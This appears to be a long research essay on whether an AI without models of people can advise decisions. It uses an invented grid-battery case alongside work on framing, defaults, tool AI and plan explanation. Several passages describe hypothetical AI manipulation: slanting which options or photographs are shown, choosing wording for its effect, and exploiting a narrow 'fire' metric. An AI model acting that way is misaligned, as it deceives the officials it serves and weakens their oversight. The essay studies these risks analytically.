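On the first three attributes, B dominates D, so the filter removes D and the official sees only A, B and C. When the fourth attribute is included, nothing dominates D, because it is the only design that displaces nobody. Compared with B, D costs $5 million more, has one more fire per 10,000 site-years and takes up a tenth of a hectare more land, but 1,500 people keep their homes. Many officials would accept that trade at once, but they don't see it when the filter uses only three attributes.

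Checking the AI's work would not reveal the problem, because every number on the page would be right. A laboratory could confirm the fire rates of A, B and C, and an accountant could confirm the costs. The AI left out D because it had no reason to count displaced people, not because it was trying to hide D or win the official's approval. Its calculations might cover the tonnes of ore each design uses, the gravel the mines move and the houses that stand on the ore, but nothing in geology makes the houses more important than the gravel.

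The AI can't make up for not knowing what people care about by counting every attribute that might matter to them, because each extra attribute leaves more designs on the list. Going from three attributes to ten raises the average number left from 49 to nearly 5,000, which makes the list too long to use.

An AI that filters options on many attributes but shows only a few can accidentally create a decoy. If it keeps D because of the fourth column but prints only the first three, D looks like a slightly worse version of B. This can make B more appealing, and the reader can't see D's one real advantage.

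### How much an AI must know to be useful

Rohin Shah generalizes this difficulty in his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Picking those out takes information, which Shah measures in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities left, and a general principle such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. In Shah's view, the most useful AI will be the one that obtains the most bits about what people want and interprets them correctly. Without that information, an AI's usefulness will be limited, like that of a rule-based phone assistant compared with the AI companion in the film *Her*. But an AI that has the information understands people well enough to model them, so the dangers return. Shah concludes that researchers should expect AI to contain human models and work out how to live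 with them.

The battery search fits this argument fairly well. Choosing one design out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information. Filtering on three attributes cuts the list to about 49 designs, which supplies nearly 8 of those bits and leaves between 5 and 6. The bits from the filter came from people as well as from chemistry, because people had said which attributes matter and whether higher or lower is better for each.

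Shah's argument is weaker on whether the AI itself must hold the information. The official supplies the last 5 or 6 bits by choosing from the final list, so the AI never needs them in advance. Some bits are also less dangerous than others. Thirteen bits that pick out a battery are of very little use for misleading the person who picked it. The argument supports the claim that a useful AI needs some knowledge of people's concerns, or someone to supply it, but gives much less support to the claim that it needs to know how people respond.

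Shah allowed for one possible exception, an AI tool that works from a formal specification, but expected it to be of limited use. A Pareto filter that uses attributes from a ministry is close to such a tool. An AI that must ask about every preference may also lose to a competitor that guesses, so Shah thought avoiding human models made sense only if developers could tolerate falling behind. That might be possible with a strong international agreement, or if one developer had a long lead.

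Another reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay raised a deeper objection, that the terms an AI uses to describe the world are themselves human. A physical description of a burning battery would give the state of every particle in it. Nobody can use such a description, so people group vast numbers of physical states under words like "fire", and they choose the groupings based on what they care about. On this view, perhaps only fundamental physics is free of human concepts, and even a supposedly neutral measure of an AI's side effects reflects human values, because it depends on how states are grouped.

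The table's fire column counts a cell that smoulders inside a steel box and a blaze that empties a school as one fire each. An AI that searches for low numbers in that column might find an electrolyte that scores zero because it never burns, but fills the building with toxic gas. The AI would be exploiting the gap between what somebody decided to count as a fire and what people fear.

A defender of the essay replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, never to keep out everything human. If a definition of "human-independent" permits only fundamental physics, it is wrong, and researchers should return to the dangers that first worried them. For the battery AI, those dangers are that the independent audit is lost and that the AI gains the means to manipulate people. The word "fire" adds little to either danger, since it doesn't help an AI predict what an official will approve.

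The critic still thought fundamental physics could serve as a benchmark. Comparing an AI's description with it would show where human choices had entered the description and where an optimiser might exploit them. The critic also warned that if developers push hard to reduce human modelling overall, the human models that remain may be implicit and hard to inspect. That is a good reason to put the attributes and their definitions in a document people can read. Writing a definition down doesn't solve the toxic gas problem, but it lets a chemist notice that the definition mentions only flames.

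### The valet and the photographs

Even with sensible attributes, someone must still decide which examples to show. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *The limits of corrigibility*. An ageing billionaire who wants to divide a fortune among several grandnephews asks a valet for the family photo albums, but there isn't time to look through them all. The valet could change the will without saying a word by putting a few charming or unpleasant pictures of one grandnephew on top. A more honest valet would bring a representative cross-section. Better still, the valet would first ask what the billionaire wants to base the decision on, then bring a cross-section of the photos relevant to that.

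Selection by effect means choosing a message for the belief or decision it will produce, as the valet who stacks the albums does. The valet who brings relevant and typical pictures uses selection by content, choosing a message for its own features, such as accuracy and relevance. Both might put the same photograph on top for different reasons, and the billionaire can't tell the reason from the photograph.

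A courier who had never met the family could not slant the selection on purpose. The courier could take every twentieth photograph and bring back a fair sample without knowing anything about the billionaire. A science-only AI is in much the same position. But it would be better to choose photographs that show what the billionaire cares about, and the courier would struggle with that. If the billionaire cares about kindness, the courier has to recognise it in a picture of a young man at a hospital bedside, which takes some understanding of people. Battery designs are easier in this respect, because once an official has named fire risk as a criterion, an AI can find the relevant figures without any psychology.

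A "representative" sample is also less neutral than it sounds, because its contents depend on what it is supposed to represent. Suppose 40 of the 49 surviving batteries are variants of one lithium chemistry because the AI happened to search that area most closely. A proportionate sample of five would contain four lithium batteries, and the official might conclude that lithium was the only serious choice. A sample with one design from each chemistry would give a different impression. Neither sample is slanted in the valet's sense, but the official should know which kind of sample they are seeing.

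Asking for criteria also has limits. Armstrong supposes that the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, while the valet knows that flattery matters too. Should the valet include evidence of flattery, or coax the billionaire into admitting that it matters? In another version, the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good, and asks the valet to explain. The valet could shape what the billionaire ends up valuing by stressing administrative costs, health, or animals.

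A science-only AI avoids the first problem because it has no private knowledge that contradicts what the official says, but it doesn't avoid the second. An official who has never thought about grid storage may assume that the columns in the first table are the things that matter. The AI's choice of columns could therefore influence the official's values even though the AI knew nothing about those values.

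### Mapmakers and navigators

Scientists who advise governments have faced a similar problem for decades. Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe two common ways of handling it. In the technocratic model, experts recommend both goals and policies, and their values can pass for scientific findings. In the decisionist model, politicians set the goals and experts only work out how to reach them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think this fails too, because people often can't tell whether they want a goal until they know what reaching it would involve.

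One alternative treats researchers as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. Researchers and the people affected by a problem first agree on what the problem is and which objectives are at stake. The researchers then explore several possible policies, including their side effects, and publish the results with the assumptions behind them and the value judgements in dispute. Public debate and a political decision follow. Later, researchers check what happened and repeat the process.

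Side effects are central to this because they can add new objectives. Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops takes land and may push up food prices, so the government has to add food security to its objectives. Food security plays the same role here as the mining column in the battery table. The government might even reconsider the 2°C target.

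In the model, other people supply much of the knowledge that a science-only AI lacks. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that researchers alone can hardly know every objective that matters to society, so they should learn from the interests, preferences and fears of the people affected. An AI could calculate consequences in the researchers' place while people supply the objectives to compare. People would also help shorten the list of options. The pathways that modellers select affect how people see the future and which strategies they adopt, according to One Earth's *New paper proposes next generation Earth system modeling frameworks*, an article about climate scenarios. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want policymakers and others with a stake to help make that selection, and want the final set to reflect objectives that people actually dispute. Under that rule, the ministry would show a battery that somebody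 argues for instead of the one nearest the middle of a cluster.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has partly worked this way. Its 2014 report on reducing emissions explored what different levels of ambition would involve, without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch cite this as an example and say that the model needs further testing. They also admit that the mapping takes an immense amount of work and provides no way to weigh one objective against another.

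A science-only AI would be less suited to the mapmaker's role than a human researcher. Climate economists who calculate that bioenergy needs a vast area of farmland will think of food prices unprompted, because they buy food themselves. A science-only AI would have the same farmland figure but no reason to mention it. It could get around this by reporting large physical differences between the options, whether or not anyone has called them important. For the batteries, it might report that B needs a mine at certain coordinates and D does not. A person with a map could then see that there is a village there and add the missing column.

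But that person has to be looking and have some reason to care. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would include representatives of everyone the problem affects, but don't specify how to find them. The 1,500 people who would lose their homes to battery B may live in another country, and a ministry buying storage for its own grid might never think to invite them.

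## Wording, order and defaults

Once the ministry has a list of batteries with correct figures for each, someone still has to decide how to present them. The page could say that battery B has 3 fires per 10,000 site-years, or that 99.97% of sites using it have no fire in a given year. Apart from the rare site that has two fires in a year, both statements report the same fact, but they can leave different impressions, especially beside battery A, which has 8 fires per 10,000 site-years. The first format makes it easy to see that A has more than twice as many fires as B. In the second, the figures are 99.92% for A and 99.97% for B, which a hurried official might treat as equal.

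This is framing, which means describing the same facts in different words, order or format, and it can change what people choose. Unlike a decoy, a frame adds no option to the list. When the wording changes how a single feature sounds, as with the fire rate, psychologists call it attribute framing. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the example of ground beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat. Kühberger considers the effect reliable but knows of no meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that measures its overall size. The effect seems to shrink or vanish when people can try the product, but an official can't try out a fire rate.

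### Lives saved and lives lost

In the most famous framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. A second group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same as in the first group's options, but only 22% chose the sure one.

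Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Square roots can illustrate this pattern. Saving 200 people is then worth √200, about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8, so the sure option looks better. When the options are described in deaths instead, 400 certain deaths weigh √400, or 20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs about 16, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains. It doesn't describe everyone, since about a quarter of the students in each group chose the other option.

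The result has held up well, though the effect was smaller in a large replication. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. That is a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and it was about as large online as in laboratories.

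One critic, David Mandel, suspected that the effect came from ambiguous wording, since "200 people will be saved" can be taken to mean "at least 200". In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) tested more precise wording and found that the effect persisted.

### Questions and answer boxes

The order of questions can matter too. Klein and colleagues repeated a 1950 survey experiment about foreign reporters. People were more willing to admit reporters from a rival country if they had first said whether that country should admit reporters from their own, presumably because they wanted to be consistent. The effect was fairly small (d = 0.30) and reached significance in only 13 of the 36 samples. An AI could cause a similar effect by asking an official whether a village should accept battery B, and then whether the ministry's own street should. The experiment did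 not test how much a battery gains from coming first on a list.

Changing a single verb had a much larger effect. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. When Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison, the effect was d = 1.96, though it varied considerably between samples. So an official might refuse to "allow" a battery near a school and also refuse to "forbid" it.

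The range of answer options can also affect what people report. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option than when the scale went up to more than four and a half (d = 0.49). Respondents seem to read the middle of a scale as normal. Suppose an AI asks how many fires are tolerable and uses the answer to filter its next thousand designs. It could get a lower number, and so reject more designs, if the highest option is "more than 3" than if it is "more than 10".

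### Defaults

A default is an option that a form has already selected, or that takes effect if the person does nothing. An organ donation form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors, or to tick it if they don't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets that compared these two kinds of form across many topics, with 73,675 people. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied widely. It was significant in the expected direction in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and significant in the opposite direction in two.

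Defaults worked better when people took them as advice from whoever designed the form, or as the status quo. This is a problem for a science-only AI because it might tick the first box on its list for no reason, and the official could read the tick as an expert recommendation.

Researchers dispute how far such findings apply to nudges in general, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing any option. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that successful experiments are more likely to be published, and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for this. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects that an average near zero can hide strong effects in both directions, and that the corrected models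 imply wide variation. Those models also assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, a shortage of negative results counts as a sign that some went unpublished, but nudges that rarely backfire would produce the same shortage.

The objection is a good one. The ministry's page will have a particular default and wording, so the average over hundreds of unrelated nudges is of little use to it. The evidence on defaults is better. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and found signs that the missing ones had large effects rather than small ones, though their test is unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reaches a similar estimate of d = 0.58 from 14 effects, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 1.00).

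### Is any presentation neutral?

Defenders of nudging often argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally, so designers may as well steer people somewhere good. Applied to an AI that asks, the first part of the argument runs:

1. To ask someone to choose, the AI must present the options in some wording and some order.
2. Wording and order affect what people choose.
3. So whatever sets the wording and order influences the choice.

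The first premise is hard to deny, since even an alphabetical list has an order. Designers may make these decisions without noticing. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* observes that people settle the features of a default "consciously or unconsciously". Even a form that leaves every box empty has a default, because the official may never reply. The AI then has to wait, stop or build something, and waiting favours whatever the grid uses now.

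The second premise is true of many displays and many people, but not all. An official who refuses any battery that can burn will pick C from any table. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the display *can* influence the choice. It probably does so most when the reader is torn or has never thought about the question, which is also when an AI has most reason to ask.

Some displays are more slanted than others. A table that gives every fire rate in the same unit is fairer than one that gives A's rate as a count of fires and B's as a percentage without fires, even if neither is neutral.

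Even if the AI will influence people anyway, it doesn't follow that it should learn psychology to correct for the effect. Psychology would help in some ways, since an AI that knew how officials read 99.92% and 99.97% could avoid that format. But to correct a choice, the AI needs to know what the person would have chosen without any frame, and the disease experiment doesn't show whether the unframed figure is 72%, 22% or something in between. An AI that picked a target would be making part of the decision itself. It could also use its knowledge of how people respond to create a slant just as well as to remove one.

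### Influence without aim

An AI aims its influence when it picks a display because of the choice that display will produce (selection by effect). To do this, it must prefer an outcome and know how people respond to each display. Suppose 60% of officials would choose B over A if a page gave the number of fires, and 45% would if it gave the percentage of sites without a fire. An AI that prefers B and knows these figures will show the number of fires, and 60% will choose B. An AI that prefers B but knows nothing about readers can only guess which page to use, so on average 52.5% will choose B. That average would be the same if it preferred A, so its preference has no effect on the result, even though it influences every official it asks.

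Current language models have some of the knowledge needed to steer people's choices through wording and defaults. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make a choice while talking to a chatbot. Before choosing, people either answered a few easy yes-or-no questions or had a demanding exchange in which they compared and memorised details about, for example, musicians' fees. Three of the choice problems varied the framing, and three varied whether one option was presented as the existing arrangement. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, each person's demographic details and the conversation so far, and asked it to predict the choice.

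The effects below are in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. When both percentages are near 50, an h of 0.2 is a gap of about 10 percentage points and an h of 0.7 is about 34. In each pair of figures, the first is the effect after the easy conversation and the second is the effect after the demanding one.

| Choice problem | Effect in people | Effect in GPT-4.1's predictions | Individual choices predicted correctly |
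|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option or gamble, as gains or losses | 0.21, 0.73 | 1.77, 2.45 | 60% |
| Restaurant distance, in miles or minutes | 0.29, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.24 | 48% |
| Bus or car, with or without an environmental message | 0.23, 0.57 | 2.22, 1.98 | 63% |
| Budget, with or without an existing plan | 0.78, 0.79 | 1.50, 0.89 | 72% |
| Investment, with or without an existing holding | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.01 | 76% |
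| College job, with or without a current post | 0.46, 0.58 | 2.78, 2.77 | 53% |

GPT-4.1 predicted individuals poorly on the framing problems. It hardly used what they had said, since its accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced people's replies with random text. It was better at recognising which displays sway a group. It reproduced all six significant effects in people, but it also showed an effect in three of the six cases where people showed none, and it greatly exaggerated most of the effects. GPT-5, a newer model, matched the human pattern in only 4 of 12 cases.

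To steer a thousand officials, an AI needs to know only the direction of an effect, not its size or which officials it will sway. The individual predictions are therefore less reassuring than they seem. However, Pilli and Nallur warn that the models may be repeating patterns from their training data, where these classic problems are common. If so, a science-only AI would lose much of this ability when its builders removed the psychology literature from its training data.

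A page can steer readers in one direction even if nobody intends it to. If an AI words each page at random, the effects tend to cancel out over many decisions, but a fixed template has the same effect every time. Suppose a template moves 10% of its readers from a safer battery to a cheaper one. If 200 officials use it, about 20 of them will buy the cheaper battery because of the layout, and that number grows with further use.

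Even people who study framing can easily slant a template this way. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case for each of four risky choices. Most of the details counted against the gamble, as they acknowledge, so anyone who read the cards had new reasons to play safe, however the choice was worded.

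Training data can also be slanted. Chandramouli and Gernand's six language models made 11,519 choices, and without cards they picked the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the problem was worded in terms of losses. An AI with this bias would favour different batteries depending on how its source documents described them, and could pass the slant on in its shortlist. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly, and they cite a 2026 study of 20 models in which reasoning models were not sensitive to the framing. More simply, a science-only AI that learned to write from manufacturers' data sheets might describe safety as manufacturers do.

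People can also supply the aim that the AI lacks. A battery company that knew how officials read percentages could offer the ministry a free template that favours batteries. Engineers could have a similar effect by accident if they tried several layouts and kept the one that officials approved fastest. This is the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, and it can select a persuasive page even if nobody knows why it persuades.

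### Remedies that need no model of the reader

A science-only AI could follow several rules that limit these effects without learning anything about its readers. There is less evidence that the rules work than that the effects exist.

One rule is to show both frames. The page would say that B has 3 fires per 10,000 site-years, so 99.97% of sites have no fire in a given year. The AI needs only arithmetic to write this. In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman described the disease problem to some people in terms of survival, to others in terms of deaths, and to a third group in both, and he treats the third group's choices as a baseline for measuring how far each single frame moves people. Kühberger's review also describes a condition with both frames in which the framing effect disappeared.

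Chandramouli and Gernand's cards offer weaker support. A reader who opened the right two saw outcomes described both as kept and as lost. Among 198 students, the sure option was 19 points more popular under gain wording than under loss wording when they had opened at most one card, and there was no clear gap when they had opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and the gain problems always came first and covered different subjects from the loss problems. In the language models, 17 of 18 gaps were smaller with cards than without. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Some of the reduction may have come from the cards' slant towards the sure option.

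Showing both frames also makes the page longer, which could backfire because the gain-loss effect in Pilli and Nallur's experiment was more than three times as large after the demanding conversation as after the easy one. The rule also works only where a statement has a definite counterpart. Every percentage has one, but a battery can also be described as "protection against blackouts" or "public money for imported minerals". These descriptions stress different aspects of the same purchase, and no calculation can list every such description.

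Fixed units are another option. If the ministry requires every fire rate to be given per 10,000 site-years, the AI can't describe each battery in the unit that makes it look safest. To comply, the AI only needs to know the conventions. The rule prevents it from choosing units to influence the decision, but also makes the effect of the required unit permanent. There is little direct evidence about units. In the restaurant problem, which compared miles with minutes, neither conversation produced a significant effect, although an earlier study had found one. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite an experiment in which putting probabilities into a standard form made language models' advice less sensitive to gain and loss wording, but that doesn't show that it would help people.

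The AI could also leave every box empty and require the official to choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues' results don't show how well this works, because they compared forms that preselect opposite options and excluded comparisons with a forced choice. Pilli and Nallur's problems are a closer test, since some participants saw the options as equals and others saw one labeled as the existing arrangement. The difference between the two groups was large for the budget, moderate for the college job and close to zero for the investment. Removing the label should remove whatever influence it has, but an empty form still needs a rule for officials who don't answer. The ministry can set that rule itself and print it on the form.

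Random order is the easiest rule to apply, but it does not remove the effects of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand randomised which option came first and still found large gaps between gain and loss wording. Random order also balances order effects only in the total. Suppose batteries A and B are equally popular, but whichever comes first gets 60% of the choices. If 500 officials see A first and 500 see B first, each battery gets 500 votes, and the total favours neither. But each official still saw a page that favoured one battery, and at least 200 of the 1,000 would have chosen differently if their page had used the other order.

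A government usually buys its grid batteries through one minister, who sees one page. Randomising the order and wording of that page stops the AI and its suppliers from choosing which way it sways the minister, but doesn't reduce how much it does so. The ministry could show the minister the same options a week later, with the order reversed and the other wording. If the answer changes, the minister hasn't yet settled how much a fire matters, and the ministry can find that out without anyone predicting how the minister thinks.

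## Explaining consequences to someone who knows less

Fixed units and empty boxes make a page fairer, but an official can still misunderstand it. Someone who takes "20-year lifetime" to mean "as good as new for 20 years" may buy the wrong battery even though the figure is accurate. To prevent this, an AI seems to need to know what the official already believes and what each sentence will add to those beliefs. This is the strongest argument for giving an AI a human model, and people have debated it since 2012.

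### A tool that only reports

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It criticised the organisation that later became MIRI, partly for assuming that a powerful AI would be an agent that acts in the world. Karnofsky preferred a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

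Tools and agents both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in the summary, because no part of the program is written to maximise anything. A science-only AI that stops at a decision point and reports its findings is a tool in this sense.

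Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the tool AI design had four "magical" components, meaning parts whose workings nobody had specified. The AI had to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, search for good plans and explain the result. He called the last component the "explain-to-the-user function".

Two examples show why it is hard to explain consequences to someone who knows less. In the first, the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn or lose the game. If you ask why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a numerical score at the end of each. In the second, an AI offers a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and no person can work out just by thinking whether the protein will fold as predicted.

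A designer might respond by requiring the AI to make its plans understandable. Yudkowsky argued that this requirement sounds harmless only when stated in English. In a more formal version, the AI models both the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation for its predicted effect on those beliefs.

The problem remains if the AI instead aims for whatever outcome it scores as good, because it might say something false that leads the user there. Even accurate reports can do harm. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI truthfully forecasts certain death, the patient dies by suicide, and the AI counts the disease as cured at no cost.

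In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a fixed program that would print the plan and answer questions about its effects, without choosing its words for the results they would produce. Yudkowsky replied that a question about effects is a question about the effects people care about. Suppose two plans would rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. An AI that doesn't know people value music may not mention the loss. If it instead lists every change to every object, the list will never end. Yudkowsky conceded that translating a superhuman plan for people, without any reasoning about what they understand, was "not unthinkable", though hard.

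The music collection and the chess game raise separate problems. The AI in the music example lacks information about people's concerns, as did the battery AI that left out the people displaced by mining. Somebody could supply that information in a list. Deep Blue's user has one concern, winning, and the computer already has that information, but the user still can't follow the answer.

Karnofsky also pointed out that developers had repeatedly built good displays for software whose inner calculations nobody could read. Yudkowsky doubted that this would last, and cited a blend of 107 algorithms that had won a million-dollar Netflix contest to predict film ratings. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had ways to see why it recommended a film, but neither of them had checked.

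Google Maps partly supports Karnofsky, because it explains routes to millions of drivers without working out what each of them believes. It can do this because its designers already knew how people read maps. But the drivers also already knew what a left turn was, so the program didn't have to explain it.

### Explanation as correction

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave the missing function a mathematical form. Earlier systems had justified their plans only in their own terms, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy. Their alternative has four parts:

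- The *AI's model* is its account of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs.
- The *reader's model* is the reader's account of the same things.
- An *explanation* is a set of corrections to the reader's model, and each correction must agree with the AI's model.
- An explanation is *complete* if, once the reader accepts it, no other plan looks better to the reader than the AI's plan.

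In words, the test for completeness is:

cost of the AI's plan in the corrected model = cost of the cheapest plan in the corrected model

The AI searches for the smallest set of corrections that passes this test. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the search with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. An operator who thinks the robot can simply drive off will see the tuck as a wasted step. The operator needs only one correction, which is that moving requires a tucked arm.

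That explanation can stop working, though. If the operator later learns that moving also requires crouching, but not that tucking makes the robot crouch, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A longer explanation that includes both facts avoids this. The plan then still looks best whatever else the operator learns about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic.

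They tested the method on four problems from each of three standard planning puzzles. They created the reader's model by randomly deleting parts of the AI's model.

| Puzzle | Differences between the models | Corrections in the shortest complete explanation | Corrections in the shortest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
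| Logistics | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

Knowing the reader's model made most of the explanation unnecessary in two of the puzzles and almost none of it in the third. The search could also be slow. For one BlocksWorld problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

No people took part in the test, and the AI received the reader's full model, which Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge a real system would have to learn. They also assume that the reader can plan as well as the AI, so their method can help readers who have some facts wrong, but not readers who have the facts right and can't reason as far as the AI. In the chess example, Deep Blue's user knows all the rules, so there may be no false belief to correct, but the user can't search billions of positions.

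*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the reader's model. But a 2018 follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, warns that even an AI with a model of its user faces the challenge of how to use it, given people's mental limits and unstated preferences. Several explanations can also tie for shortest, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. To pick the one users prefer, an AI would need to know how people react to explanations as well as what they believe.

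The method also treats the AI's model as the truth, so if the AI has misjudged its results, it will steer the reader towards its mistake. Suppose the AI expects an electrolyte to last 20 years when it will last 12. If an official rightly expects 12, the AI will tell them to expect 20. Knowing the official's beliefs would not help the AI find its error, and might make its report more convincing.

### One correction out of forty

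An invented case with the batteries shows how much work a reader's model can save. Take batteries A, B and C again, and count each fire per 10,000 site-years as $5 million. With fires included, A costs $130 million, B $125 million and C $150 million. The AI recommends B. Its calculation relies on 40 assumptions, and the official shares 37 of them. The other three are:

| Assumption | AI | Official | What the official's belief changes |
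|---|---|---|---|
| Life of B's electrolyte | 20 years | 10 years, then a $15 million refill | Raises B's total to $140 million |
| Cost of A's casing | $4 million | $6 million | Raises A's total to $132 million |
| Land needed for C | 4 hectares | 5 hectares | Nothing, because the total excludes land |

The official thinks A is best, at $132 million. Correcting their belief about the casing or the land doesn't change that. Correcting their belief about the electrolyte lowers their estimate for B to $125 million, so they agree with the AI. An AI that knows the official's beliefs can therefore write a single sentence saying that the electrolyte lasts for 20 years.

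Without a model of how the official thinks, the AI must state all 40 assumptions or guess which to mention. If it picks five at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of including the one about the electrolyte. Stating all 40 is safer, but at a minute each they take 40 minutes to read, and a real design would rest on far more.

The AI can do better than guess, though. It can change one assumption in its calculation at a time and see whether the answer changes, which engineers call sensitivity analysis. The cost of the casing can't change the ranking, because even with a free casing A would cost $126 million, still more than B. The electrolyte can, because a refill costing more than $5 million would put A ahead. If six of the 40 assumptions can change the ranking, the AI can list those six without knowing anything about the official.

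Sensitivity analysis requires a rough estimate of how wrong a belief might be, and it can miss errors that matter only in combination. Forty assumptions make 780 pairs, which the AI could check quickly, but the list of pairs that matter might be long. More seriously, the official's mistake may not correspond to anything on the AI's list of assumptions. That list can include the fact that B holds 80% of its charge after 20 years, but a chemical calculation has no item for the official's belief that "lifetime" means "as good as new".

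So a model of the reader does help, though by less than the comparison of one sentence with 40 suggests. It is also more dangerous than it looks, because an AI that knows the official's beliefs and exchange rate can work out that mentioning the electrolyte will produce a vote for B and that keeping quiet will produce a vote for A. As long as the official reasons consistently, builders can't give an AI detailed knowledge of what the official understands and cares about without also enabling it to predict how the official will respond.

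### From a probability to a word

In the forty-assumption case, each belief was either right or wrong. Usually the AI will have only a probability, and the official may want a plain word such as "safe". The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't choose such words on the evidence alone. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* summarises his argument: evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let decision-makers judge whether those are high enough.

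Jeffrey's answer seems ideal for a science-only AI, which could report only a probability, such as a 95% chance that a battery meets the fire standard. But Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers often have to fit their probabilities to a coarser scale that policymakers can use, and that doing so involves a value judgement.

Suppose the ministry's form offers only "safe" and "unproven". Let the harm from calling a safe battery "unproven" be 1, and the harm from calling a dangerous one "safe" be 9. At a 95% probability of safety, writing "safe" has an expected harm of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and writing "unproven" has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The AI should write "safe". If a dangerous battery does 99 units of harm instead of 9, the expected harm from writing "safe" rises to 4.95, and the AI should write "unproven". In general, if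 the harm is L, the cut-off is:

probability of safety = L ÷ (L + 1)

This gives 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99, although the chemistry is the same in both cases. A form with five grades instead of two has four such cut-offs, so a finer scale makes each judgement smaller but does not remove it. The AI may also have only a range, such as 85% to 95%, in which case a cut-off at 90% does not determine which word to use.

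The ministry could choose L itself. The AI would then know a little about people's concerns but nothing about how officials read. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) doubts that people can hand over their values in this way, because a word has many uses. In an example Winsberg takes from Jeffrey, a belt buckle's failure is embarrassing in a classroom but can be fatal on a mountain. Likewise, a battery that is safe enough for an empty desert may not be for a site beside a school, so the ministry would need a separate cut-off for each kind of site, and it can't foresee them all.

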